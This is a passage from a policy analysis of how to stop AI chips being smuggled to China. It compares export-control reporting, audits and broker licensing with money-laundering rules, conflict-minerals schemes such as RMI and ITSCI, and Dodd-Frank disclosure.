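
### What chip sellers report today

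Before most controlled goods leave the United States, the exporter must file an electronic declaration that names the recipient. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia needs no such declaration because it never passes through the United States.

The November 2026 rule adds a reporting requirement that applies wherever the shipment starts. Sales to American-owned buyers in the rule's five high-risk countries are exempt from the licence requirement, but whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report the sale, Morrison Foerster explains.

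Sellers have to file these reports whether or not they suspect anything, but reporting a suspicion is voluntary. A seller with an unresolved red flag can cancel the order without reporting it. BIS encourages tips and reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. In 2023 it announced that it would also treat deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty.

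Someone anonymously tipped off BIS about the deal for the 750 servers, but no rule required the server maker to report it, even when the same middleman allegedly came back with another Thai company. A bank in the server maker's position would have had to report each attempt within about a month.

Congress could give chip sellers the same reporting duty, but a deadline of 30 days after detection would be too late for goods that can't be called back. Sellers would also worry about incriminating themselves, because a seller that reports a suspicion and then ships the order has documented its own suspicion.

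British money-laundering law deals with both problems. A firm that suspects a transaction can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before going ahead. It may proceed if the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, and consent gives it a defence against a money-laundering charge. If the agency refuses, the firm must wait up to 31 more days while investigators decide whether to go to court. A chip seller could likewise report a suspicious order before shipping and wait a fixed time for BIS to object. It would be protected only if it had told BIS everything relevant. Chip orders often take weeks to deliver anyway, so the delay needn't alert the buyer.

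### Notifying BIS of large transfers

Grunewald and Fist propose requiring a report on every large transfer, suspicious or not. The rule would cover transfers involving a foreign place or company in which more than 100 items in the export category for servers with restricted chips change location or owner. Whoever starts the transaction would send BIS a standard form within a month, and BIS would store the information in a database. They believe BIS could do this under its existing powers and budget.

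Smugglers would not report a shipment to Shenzhen, but honest firms would report the earlier sales, so BIS would know which company last had the servers. If the servers later turned up in China, that company would have to explain why it had reported no transfer. Failing to report would itself be a violation, and proving it would usually be easier than proving what a seller knew. BIS could put offenders on the Entity List and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them.

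Grunewald and Fist expect the cost to be small, because large sellers probably already track this information and small ones have few transactions to report. They are probably right about sellers, but their argument is less convincing for BIS, which would need analysts to search the database. Elsewhere they cite a think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which recommended giving BIS $25 million to modernise its technology and pay for data and analysts.

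The deadline is a weakness. In the Supermicro case, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers allegedly went to China within about three weeks, so reports filed a month later would have helped investigators but not stopped the shipments. Advance notice would be better for large orders. BIS used it in October 2023, when it created an exception that let companies sell certain weaker chips to China if they notified the agency 25 days beforehand.

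The threshold may also be too high. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, a buyer could acquire 800 chips without triggering a report, and several shell companies could each do the same.

### The Cloud Security Act

Cloud companies face a different obstacle, because federal law generally forbids them to disclose customers' data or records to officials without legal process. The Cloud Security Act, a bill by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican John Moolenaar, would let them report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department when the customer is linked to an American adversary, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

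In the same announcement, Moolenaar said the bill would require cloud companies to verify their users' identities, but the announcement's description of the bill mentions only voluntary reports.

The *Cloud Security Act* (2026) was introduced in the U.S. House as H.R. 9546 on 30 June. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

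When they proposed it, renting computing power to Chinese companies was generally lawful. BIS had taken that view in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrowed the exemption but is aimed at overseas data centres. Chips that stay in the United States are never exported, so American cloud companies can apparently still rent them to many Chinese customers. Voluntary reports would be most useful for these rentals, since officials have no licence applications to read.

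The bill would give cloud companies part of the legal protection that banks have, without the duty to report. A company that reports a large customer may therefore lose the revenue to a competitor that does not report. The bill would still help companies that want to report but whose lawyers now advise against it.

### What a flag means

Any monitoring system will flag some honest buyers, and when diversion is rare, they can easily outnumber the smugglers it flags. Suppose sellers receive 10,000 orders a year and 1 percent of them end in diversion. A screen catches 80 percent of the bad orders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

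| | Diverted | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged orders, about 14 percent, are real cases. The same calculation in general form divides the rate of correct flags by the rate of all flags:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

A seller that refused every flagged order would turn away 495 honest customers. But the flag is still useful, because a flagged order has about a 1 in 7 chance of being diverted, compared with 1 in 100 for orders overall, which is high enough to justify a phone call to the landlord.

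Reducing false alarms would help more than raising the catch rate. Catching every diverted order would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 17 percent, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest orders instead of 5 percent would raise it to 45 percent.

A second check has a similar effect. Suppose reviewers investigate all 575 orders and are as accurate as the screen. They would stop 64 of the diverted orders and about 25 honest ones, so 72 percent of the orders they stopped would be diverted. But 36 of the original 100 diverted orders would now get through. These figures also assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which they won't if both rely on the same forged lease.

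This problem is much harder for banks. If one payment in 100,000 were illicit, the same screen would flag about 6,250 payments for every real case. A bank also can't spend a day investigating a payment of a few thousand dollars.

Chip sellers can afford to investigate. Reviewing 575 orders at 20 hours each would take 11,500 hours, the work of about seven full-time staff for the whole industry. An order of 100 B300 servers is worth over $50 million at American prices, and 20 hours of staff time at $100 an hour would add $2,000.

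One drawback of the small number of orders is that chip sellers have only a few confirmed diversion cases to learn from, whereas banks can adjust their software using millions of transactions. Sellers would probably do better with simple rules and experienced reviewers than with an elaborate statistical model.

### Which orders to look at

American drug distributors have a duty that is closer to chip sales than the banks' is. They must report orders of controlled drugs that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart substantially from a customer's normal pattern. The alleged front company in the Supermicro case would have met the first and last of these tests, and its orders did prompt holds and audits. For chips, some other patterns are worth monitoring too:

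| Pattern | Who could see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders grow much faster than the buyer's premises or capital | Server maker or distributor | A new cloud company has found large investors |
| Several small buyers share an address, phone number or payer | BIS or Nvidia, if it combines sellers' records | The buyers belong to one group or use the same agent |
| A new company places a similar order soon after another's fails | BIS or Nvidia, if sellers report refusals | A broker has found a better-qualified client |
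| Someone other than the buyer pays, or the payment route changes late | The seller and the banks | A lender is financing the purchase |
| The servers go to a warehouse or trading company | The seller and the shipping company | The data centre isn't ready |
| The buyer never asks for repairs or spare parts | The server maker | The buyer has its own technicians and stock |

Patterns that involve several buyers matter most for small-scale smuggling. In one of the two main routes in Grunewald and Fist's estimate, shell companies posing as different kinds of business each buy a relatively small number of chips from resellers. Each order may look harmless to the reseller. Banks must add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, so customers can't avoid the $10,000 rule by splitting a deposit. For servers, BIS would need to add up purchases over several months, and across buyers that share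 an owner, an address or a source of money.

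## Approving and auditing the firms that goods must pass through

A smuggler who splits a purchase among twenty small buyers is hard to catch by checking one order at a time. It may be easier to approve or audit the firms at a control point, a stage of the supply chain where most of the goods pass through a few firms. Minerals buyers do this with smelters. For AI chips, the United States has tried it with chip factories and data centres.

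### The OECD's five steps

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, first published guidance on minerals from war zones in 2011. The guidance is voluntary, but the American and European rules on conflict minerals both lean on it. The current edition, OECD (2016), asks companies to:

1. set up management systems, with a written policy, a responsible senior manager and records of where minerals came from
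2. identify and assess the risks in their supply chain
3. respond to those risks
4. have independent auditors check the due diligence of smelters and refiners
5. report publicly on what they have done

Firms between the mine and the smelter do most of the work. A local exporter has to tell its buyer which mine the ore came from, when and how miners dug it, who has handled it since, and who owns the exporter. It also has to disclose every payment to officials, soldiers or armed groups. Each buyer passes this information on, and the smelter keeps it for at least five years. Companies can also send joint teams to the region to check the facts. One of the OECD's red flags is ore from a country that claims to produce more than its known reserves could plausibly yield. This resembles a data centre ordering more chips than it has the electricity to run.

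Companies that buy the metal have much less to do. A phone maker should find out which smelters are in its supply chain and judge whether their checks are good enough, but it doesn't have to trace its tin to a mine. That would usually be impossible, because smelters mix ore from many mines and the metal ends up in tiny amounts in many components. The smelter is the last firm that can know where the ore came from, and there are few enough smelters to audit.

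On the third step, OECD's *Responsible Business Conduct* advises companies to drop only the suppliers linked to the worst harms, such as serious human rights abuses or the funding of armed groups, and to keep working with the others while using their influence to improve them. This makes sense for mining, where a boycott can cost honest miners their income. It would be bad advice for a chip seller with doubts about a distributor, because the seller may never recover servers it ships while the distributor improves.

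### Inside a smelter audit

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body founded in 2008, runs the main audit programme. It has more than 500 member companies, according to Gabos (2026), *The Responsible Minerals Initiative*. One electronics company has little influence over a smelter in another country, but a smelter can't easily ignore hundreds of companies asking for the same audit. Their influence is weaker further up the chain, among traders and miners, which is another reason to stop the audits at the smelter.

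RMI approves the outside audit firms and reviews their performance. A senior auditor must lead each team. RMI also monitors the auditors through a shadowing programme, and each report goes through three rounds of quality review.

During the visit, the auditors walk through the plant, read documents, interview managers and check a sample of transactions. They look at how the smelter establishes the country of origin and what extra checks it makes on material from conflict areas. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *How does the RMAP audit work?* adds that they review the smelter's system for tracking material inside the plant.

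A sample is more likely to include a bad purchase when bad purchases are common. Suppose that 2 percent of a smelter's purchases are bad and the auditor picks 30 at random. The chance of picking at least one bad purchase is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. If 10 percent are bad, the chance rises to 96 percent. An audit is therefore likely to include some of the bad ore if a smelter buys it routinely, but may well miss an occasional lot. Even when the sample includes a bad purchase, the auditor will notice only if something in the file looks wrong.

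A smelter that passes goes on a public list, which in recent years has included somewhat more than 200 smelters and refiners of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. One that fails gets a plan for correcting the problems and free technical help. If it doesn't correct them, it stays off the list or loses its place. Members can avoid buying from unlisted smelters and refiners, so losing a place can be expensive. But the programme is voluntary, and a refiner whose customers don't care about the list can ignore it.

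The audit's main limitation is that it tests the smelter's procedures and paperwork. Auditors normally don't visit the mines, so they depend on what other people recorded there.

### Tags on bags of ore

ITSCI, a scheme the tin and tantalum industries set up around 2010, provides those records for much of the tin, tantalum and tungsten from Central Africa. It works in the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring countries, including Rwanda.

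At an approved mine, a government agent weighs each bag of ore, seals it with a numbered tag, and writes the number, weight and date in a logbook. When a processor cleans and combines the ore, an agent replaces the mine tags with new ones and records which mine bags went into each new bag. The exporter sends the tag numbers with the shipment. A smelter can then trace a bag to a mine, and ITSCI can check whether a mine's tagged output is more than its miners could have dug.

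The tag doesn't prove where the ore came from. Ore looks much the same wherever it comes from, many of the agents are badly paid, and UN investigators have documented people selling tags. ITSCI also depends on levies on the minerals it tags, so it loses income when it turns ore away.

In *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), the campaign group Global Witness reported that smuggled ore and ore from mines controlled by armed groups were entering the ITSCI scheme on a large scale. It estimated that up to 90 percent of the minerals tagged in one part of South Kivu, a province in eastern Congo, in early 2021 had not come from approved mines. It also quoted industry insiders who believed that most of Rwanda's mineral exports in earlier years had come from Congo.

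ITSCI rejected the report and denied that it had knowingly let smuggled ore into the scheme. It says it runs a due diligence programme that records incidents and follows them up, and does not certify that every bag is conflict-free. That is a fair description of due diligence under the OECD guidance, but a smelter deciding whether to accept a bag has little choice but to treat the tag as a certificate. In October 2022 RMI stopped recognising ITSCI's checks.

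### The mines at Rubaya

The mines at Rubaya, a town in North Kivu, produce about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. In April 2024 M23, a rebel group that the UN says Rwanda supports, captured the town. Rwanda denies supporting the group.

UN investigators reported in December 2024 that M23 was running the mines, issuing permits to diggers and traders and raising about $800,000 a month from taxes on the trade. At least 150 tonnes of the ore had gone to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production. The investigators called this mixing the worst contamination of the region's mineral supply they had recorded. ITSCI has suspended its work around Rubaya, but its tags were still in use in Rwanda, where ore that crosses the border unrecorded can get one.

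In August 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Congolese mining cooperative and two Hong Kong exporters over ore from Rubaya, in a case about an earlier period when a militia other than M23 held some of the mines. Mining continued under M23, and in January 2026 a collapse at one of the sites killed more than 200 people, according to rebel-appointed officials.

A tagging scheme can withdraw from a mine that rebels have captured, but it can't stop the mining or the demand for ore elsewhere. A chip's serial number is more reliable than a tag, so smugglers instead falsify the record of where the chip is and who is using it. If a scheme for tracking chips covered Malaysia but not Thailand, a chip could also disappear from one and turn up in the other with new paperwork, as the ore did in Rwanda.

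### Licensing the middlemen

Arms-export rules also cover brokers, who arrange sales between others and may never handle the weapons. Since the late 1990s, anyone who brokers arms under American jurisdiction has had to register with the State Department, pay an annual fee (now $3,000), and name the company's owners and senior officers. Even after registering, a broker needs approval for each transaction involving many kinds of weapon, and must report its brokering every year.

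These rules cover Americans wherever they live, foreigners working in the United States, and foreign companies that Americans own or control. The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, also requires its members to regulate brokers, but lets them choose how. In 2007 a UN expert group found that only about 40 countries had specific laws on arms brokering, so a broker could work from a country without them.

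Brokers appear in most of the large chip cases. One in Malaysia set up the shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s, and others allegedly connected Chinese buyers with the Supermicro defendants. BIS has no register of people who arrange chip sales. If it had one modelled on the arms rules, Tommy Shad English, the American who allegedly ordered 750 servers for a Thai company, would have had to disclose his role and get approval for the deal. He might have lied, but officials could then have acted on the false filing, and they would have had a record of his first attempt when he came back with another Thai company.

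A law like the American one on arms would not reach the Malaysian broker. BIS could instead put the duty on the seller by forbidding sales of controlled chips through any middleman, foreign or American, who isn't on the register. The fee would not deter a smuggler, so the register would be useful mainly if somebody checked the applicants and removed the bad ones.

### Why a chip audit has to look forward

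An auditor who visits a smelter checks whether an armed group profited from the ore before it arrived, and nothing the smelter's customers do later can change the answer. But a chip that has a legitimate user on the day of the audit could be with an illegitimate one a month later, so the auditor has to look at how chips are used throughout their working lives.

The chip supply chain is also narrowest before the risky stage, which limits what an audit there can catch. In minerals, ore from a huge number of diggers goes to a few hundred smelters, so a smelter audit comes after the risky stage. Chips come from one dominant designer and one main foundry and then go to thousands of buyers, so even a perfect audit of Nvidia's sales office could still reveal nothing about what a data centre in Johor does with its servers next year.

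A useful audit would have to take place at the data centre, or at the cloud company that runs it. The auditor would compare the serial numbers of the chips the company had bought with those it had installed, returned or scrapped. The auditor would also check the billing records for the whole period since the last visit, because a list of current customers would leave out any who had since left. For each large customer, the auditor would need to know how much computing power the customer rented and where its ultimate parent company is based.

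Even that may not settle whether the company has obeyed the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the programs online shops use to suggest products. A Chinese retailer could rent a thousand servers for this purpose without needing a licence, and could in principle train a language model on them. Someone would have to find out what the retailer was really running without reading its private data.

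The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how computing power accumulates and is used over time. It predicts that this approach will depend more on companies' day-to-day compliance, which would make it more like supervising a bank than stopping shipments at customs.

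### The foundry rule

Manufacturers can check some facts about a chip at the factory, such as how powerful it is and who designed it. TSMC got this wrong in a very expensive case.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors. Huawei was on the Entity List, so TSMC could not lawfully make such chips for it. TSMC had made a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that wasn't on the list. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the authorities. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, but BIS added it to the list in January 2025.

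According to Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), more than 2 million pieces of silicon reached Huawei in this way. Huawei's most advanced processor at the time used two, so that would be enough for about a million processors. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled Nvidia chips, although Huawei's processors are less powerful. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* blamed the shipments to Huawei on TSMC's weak checks of who its end customers were.

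The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, formally titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule presumes that any processor made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology, or newer, is a controlled AI chip meant for data centres. The foundry can ship the processor without the licence such a chip would need only if someone BIS trusts vouches that it is less powerful.

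That covers a very wide range of products, because manufacturers have used this technology in phones, cars and network equipment since the mid-2010s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that a harmless chip can be held up if nobody reliable will vouch for it. One of the paper's two authors, Fang-Wei Lin, used to be a lawyer at TSMC.

The rule originally gave most designers three ways to avoid its restrictions. Two depend on the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. The limit is normally 30 billion, with higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. An H100 has 80 billion. The count takes place at packaging, when a factory puts the finished silicon into its casing, because a designer could otherwise order several small pieces of silicon and have them joined into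 one powerful chip.

| Who vouches | What they confirm | Open to designers in or owned from the countries restricted in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer that BIS has approved or authorised | The chip's performance is below the controlled level | Yes, if BIS accepts the designer |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself | The transistor count is below the limit | No |
| A packaging company that BIS has approved | The transistor count is below the limit | No |

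To become an approved designer, a company applies to BIS, and a committee of officials from several departments decides. The committee considers the applicant's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse of its products, and its relationships with other companies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers that have no Chinese parent company and are in Taiwan or a close American ally. These designers must give the foundry information about themselves and their sales, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

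The temporary arrangement was due to become stricter in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed this to 31 December. After that, a designer will count as authorised only for 180 days after it applies for full approval.

The November 2026 rule closed both transistor-counting routes to designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in one of its five high-risk countries or in China, Russia or another country that BIS treats as a security risk. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a design company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the count. 이 counts 24 approved packaging companies worldwide, six of them Korean, and reports fears that Korean factories will lose business. Small design companies without approved status had been the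 main users of the transistor-counting routes.

An honest start-up in Singapore that designs chips for hearing aids now needs BIS's approval or a licence if it uses this technology. The rule therefore burdens companies that never planned to make an AI chip. But it depends on things that a foundry can measure, and a foundry can count transistors far more reliably than a sales office can find out who is behind a Malaysian cloud company.

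Its weak point is still identifying the customer. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relays a claim that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could buy advanced AI chips from TSMC despite the rule, because of the disputed gap in the ultimate-parent test. A shell company can also still register as a designer in a country the November changes don't cover and use an approved packager.

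### Approved data centres

BIS has had a validated end-user programme since 2007. An approved foreign company can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment, in return for more scrutiny of the company. In October 2024 BIS opened the programme to data centres that want AI chips. An applicant must describe its owners, its customers and its physical and computer security, and agree to inspections by American officials. A committee from several departments then decides whether to approve the application.

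In January 2025 the AI diffusion rule made this kind of approval central to chip exports. Most countries would have had a national limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, according to CSIS. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could apply for "universal" status and build data centres in many countries, while others could apply for "national" status in one country. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents needed neither status and didn't count towards the limit.

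CSIS doubted that BIS could keep track of all this. For small orders, the agency would have relied on the buyer's own statement of how much it had already bought, and a buyer that had used up its allowance could have had another company order more. Data centres would also have found it hard to decide whether to seek national status, because they would have had to show trade secrets to the American government and perhaps give up Chinese business.

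The Trump administration never enforced the diffusion rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the limits that gave the universal and national categories their purpose. The 2024 programme does not depend on the diffusion rule, but there is little public sign that it has become an important route for AI chips. The government has preferred individual licences and agreements with particular countries. In the five countries with new licence requirements, American-owned buyers now have an advantage because they are exempt. Ownership is easier to check than security, but having an American parent company does not prove that a data centre keeps good track of its chips.

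Approved status is also worth less to a company if politics can end it. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw validated status from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, two Korean memory makers. The two companies have since needed annual permission. A data-centre operator might reasonably hesitate to open its customer records to American inspectors in return for a status it could lose after the next election.

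### Authorised importers

Grunewald has proposed going further by allowing American chips to be sold abroad only to authorised importers, which would keep the hardware and rent out its computing power. A company in Jakarta that needed 2,000 chips would rent them from one of these importers instead of owning them. Small orders would be exempt, so a university could still buy a few servers.

This would give the chip trade the narrow point it lacks near its users. An importer that never resells chips has no innocent reason to move one out of its data centres except for repair or scrapping, so a missing serial number would be a clear warning. Renting also allows finer control, because a provider can cut off a suspicious customer. Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that governments can regulate rented computing power more flexibly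 and precisely than physical chips.

The auditing would be manageable too, though BIS would need more staff than the six officers Grunewald and Fist counted for most of Asia. If there were 60 authorised importers, and three auditors spent two working weeks at each of them twice a year, the audits would take 3,600 working days a year, or about 16 full-time auditors.

This would have stopped the Malaysian shell company from buying its 2,400 H100s directly. It would also have stopped the Thai companies in the 750-server case, unless they had first obtained authorisation. The alleged front company in the Supermicro case said it was buying for its own use, so it would have had to either rent or apply for authorisation. If it had applied, an official rather than a salesperson would have reviewed its empty data-centre space.

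Megaspeed is a harder test. On paper, it was the kind of firm that would apply to be an authorised importer, since it was a cloud company and an official Nvidia partner. If officials had checked only its registration and its shareholder, they might well have approved it, and that approval would have reassured everyone who sold to it. The scheme therefore needs a thorough first review, including of who is paying for the chips, and regular audits afterwards.

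Smugglers could also buy chips inside the United States, as the companies in California and Florida allegedly did, and a rule on foreign buyers would not cover those purchases.

### How small is a small order?

If the exemption were too generous, it could undo much of the scheme. The table shows how many shell companies it would take to buy 280,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in 2025, if each company bought the most the exemption allowed in a year. It assumes a shell company costs $5,000 to set up.

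| Exemption per buyer per year, in H100-equivalents | Shell companies needed | Cost of setting them up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (about one server) | 35,000 | $175 million |
| 100 | 2,800 | $14 million |
| 1,700, as in the diffusion rule | 165 | $0.8 million |

The chips would be worth about $14 billion at the price in the Malaysian case, so the cost of registering companies would deter nobody, even in the top row. The hard part would be finding directors, addresses, bank accounts and willing resellers for thousands of companies without anyone noticing. An organised group could manage this with a limit of 1,700, but a limit of 8 or even 100 would probably make smuggling on the present scale impractical, provided that BIS counted purchases across all sellers and treated companies with the same owner as one buyer.

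Small-scale smuggling would continue under any limit. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a case in which Shanghai Maritime University asked for bids to supply two A800 data-centre chips and ten gaming cards. The university has supplied a research institute that belongs to a state-owned defence shipbuilder. Any exemption useful to an honest university would also let through an order for two chips. But two chips can't train a leading AI model, and a scheme that limited smugglers to such quantities would achieve most of its purpose.

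### Who would own the world's computing power?

The most serious objection is that the scheme would concentrate computing power in a few companies, probably American ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have large compliance departments and data centres in many countries, and could get authorisation long before a new company in Brazil. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the diffusion rule would have a similar effect, shifting chips to the big American cloud companies operating abroad. A local cloud company without authorisation would have to rent computing power from its competitors.

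This would have several drawbacks for customers. Renting usually costs more than owning for anyone who keeps the chips busy for years, and it would cost even more if a country had only two or three authorised importers. Some users also don't want to rent from a foreign company at any price. A 2018 American law lets investigators demand data from American cloud companies even when it is stored abroad, which matters to a hospital or a defence ministry. BIS could reduce these problems by authorising at least one locally owned importer in each large market, though each extra importer would also need auditing.

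Foreign governments would object as well. The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster, and even that rule let foreign companies own their chips. The November 2026 rule was much narrower, yet Singapore responded at once by defending its reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It also said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reports that the reaction in Malaysia was partly practical, with calls for clearer guidance and more support for companies that now need licences.

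The United States can put pressure on other governments. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions or further licence requirements. But American inspectors need the host government's cooperation to visit a data centre, and a government that feels bullied may refuse. It may also encourage its companies to buy Chinese chips, which are not subject to American audits.

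A worldwide ban on selling to anyone else therefore looks like too much to start with. BIS could begin with the five countries where it already requires licences. It could approve large orders there quickly if the buyer is an authorised importer that accepts audits, and review other large orders individually. American-owned importers would have to accept the same audits in return for their exemption. Companies could still apply to own their chips, so the scheme would give less protection than Grunewald's, and some smugglers would move to other countries. But within a year or two, BIS would learn whether its auditors can tell an honest cloud company from one like Megaspeed, before it applied the scheme to every foreign customer.

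## Requiring companies to publish what they found

Smelter audits work only if the smelters' customers care about the results. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act gave American companies a reason to care by making them publish what they know about the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. The law doesn't ban metal from Congolese war zones, but its supporters hoped that consumers, investors and campaigners would put pressure on any company that reported bad findings.

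### Section 1502, step by step

The law covers companies, including foreign ones, that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and either make products that need any of the four metals or pay someone else to make them. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out what these companies must do each year.

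A company starts with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The rule doesn't prescribe a method, but the company has to act in good faith. Most companies send their suppliers a standard questionnaire, and the suppliers question their own suppliers, until someone can name the smelter. If the company concludes that the metals came from scrap, or from outside the Democratic Republic of Congo and the nine countries around it, it says so in a short public filing called Form SD and is done.

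If a company has reason to believe the metals may have come from those countries, it must investigate their source and who has handled them since. Nearly all companies follow the OECD's five steps to do this. The company then publishes a longer conflict minerals report on what it did and found.

The original rule also required an independent audit of that report. The auditor checks whether the company designed its investigation properly and carried it out as described, but not whether the metal financed a war. A company can legally use tantalum that financed a militia, as long as it reports honestly.

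### What survived the courts

Three business lobbies, led by the National Association of Manufacturers, challenged the rule. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of it but struck down a requirement that companies say which of their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held that forcing companies to say this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

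American courts let the government require companies to state plain facts in advertising and on labels. In *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015), the D.C. Circuit reconsidered the minerals case in light of its recent decision upholding country-of-origin labels on meat, and reached the same result. The vote was 2 to 1, Courthouse News reported. The law firm Akin Gump noted that the 2014 ruling left the SEC free to compile its own public list of products from what companies had told it.

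The SEC never published such a list. In 2014, its staff told companies that they didn't have to label their products and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, only seven submitted an audit.

The staff retreated further in April 2017, when they said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the short form and left out the investigation. The SEC's acting chair had also told them to look for a "descriptor" that would satisfy the court, according to Weil's *Conflict Minerals Update* (2017). Nine years later that search had produced nothing, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) describes the rules as at a "practical standstill", with the 2017 statement still in effect. Companies must still make the inquiry and publish the short form. The staff's statement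 doesn't bind the commissioners, who could start enforcing the rest of the rule.

Repeal looks more likely than enforcement. In June, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump asking him to end the requirements, or at least revise or waive them. They argued that the rule keeps American firms out of Central Africa and leaves its minerals to China. The committee had approved a repeal bill in January by 30 votes to 24, according to WTFVote's bill-tracking page *119-hr7085* (2026).

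### The European version

The European Union put the duty on importers of the ores and metals, not on companies that use the metals in products. A firm that imports more than 100 kilograms of gold metal a year has to investigate its suppliers, but a firm that imports a million finished phones does not. The regulation applies to conflict areas anywhere in the world, so an importer can't avoid it by switching from Congo to another country at war.

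An importer gives its audit reports to a national authority, which can inspect the firm and order it to correct failings. The importer also publishes a yearly account of its policies and practices, leaving out its business secrets.

An importer is only a step or two from the smelter, whereas a phone maker may be ten steps away. An authority can also supervise importers more easily than the public can read a thousand filings. But the regulation has been in force only since 2021, and there is little evidence yet of its effects in mining areas. Almost everything researchers know about compulsory publication comes from the American rule.

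### What companies managed to find out

Most companies that investigated still couldn't say where their metals came from. GAO estimated from a random sample of 100 filings that 62 percent of the companies that investigated for their 2023 reports could not determine the origin. GAO (2016) found 67 percent for 2015, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* found 53 percent for 2022. Much of the variation may be chance because the samples are small, but the estimates show no steady improvement.

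The share of companies whose first inquiry gave them a preliminary view of their minerals' origin rose from about 49 percent in 2015 to 63 percent in 2023. The difficulties come further along the supply chain. About two-thirds of companies in the 2023 sample blamed the chain's complexity or suppliers that didn't give information for each product, and 43 percent received incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers listed the smelters for everything they sold, including products the company asking had never bought.

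Companies knew even less about who had profited. In 2015, about 97 percent of those that investigated could not tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. By 2023, 15 percent said they could tell, and all of them reported that their minerals had not. Those reports may be accurate, since a company that can trace its metal probably chose careful suppliers. But a company with bad news also had good reason to say it couldn't tell, because that answer carried no penalty.

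The filings did tell outsiders more about smelters, giving auditors and campaigners many more names to check. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) counts 1,041 important smelters and refiners that companies named in the first years of reporting, compared with about 180 that were publicly known before. Some of these may be traders or duplicate entries, because companies built their lists from suppliers' answers.

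### What happened to trade

*No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026), written for the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, measures what the rule cost companies and how it affected exports from the region.

She estimated the cost by comparing companies that filed under the rule with others in the same industry, before and after July 2010. Administrative costs per dollar of sales rose 4.2 percent at the regulated companies, and their sales fell by about 3 percent. The cost increase was clearest among companies that had to publish the longer report.

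Her dollar figures are less convincing. She puts the cost of the longer report at about $30,000 a year, or 2.8 percent of average administrative costs of $1.08 million. But the regulated companies had average sales of more than $5 billion, and a company of that size would normally spend hundreds of millions on administration. If the true average was $1.08 billion, the same calculation gives $30 million a year, far too much for one report. The percentages may therefore also reflect other changes at these companies.

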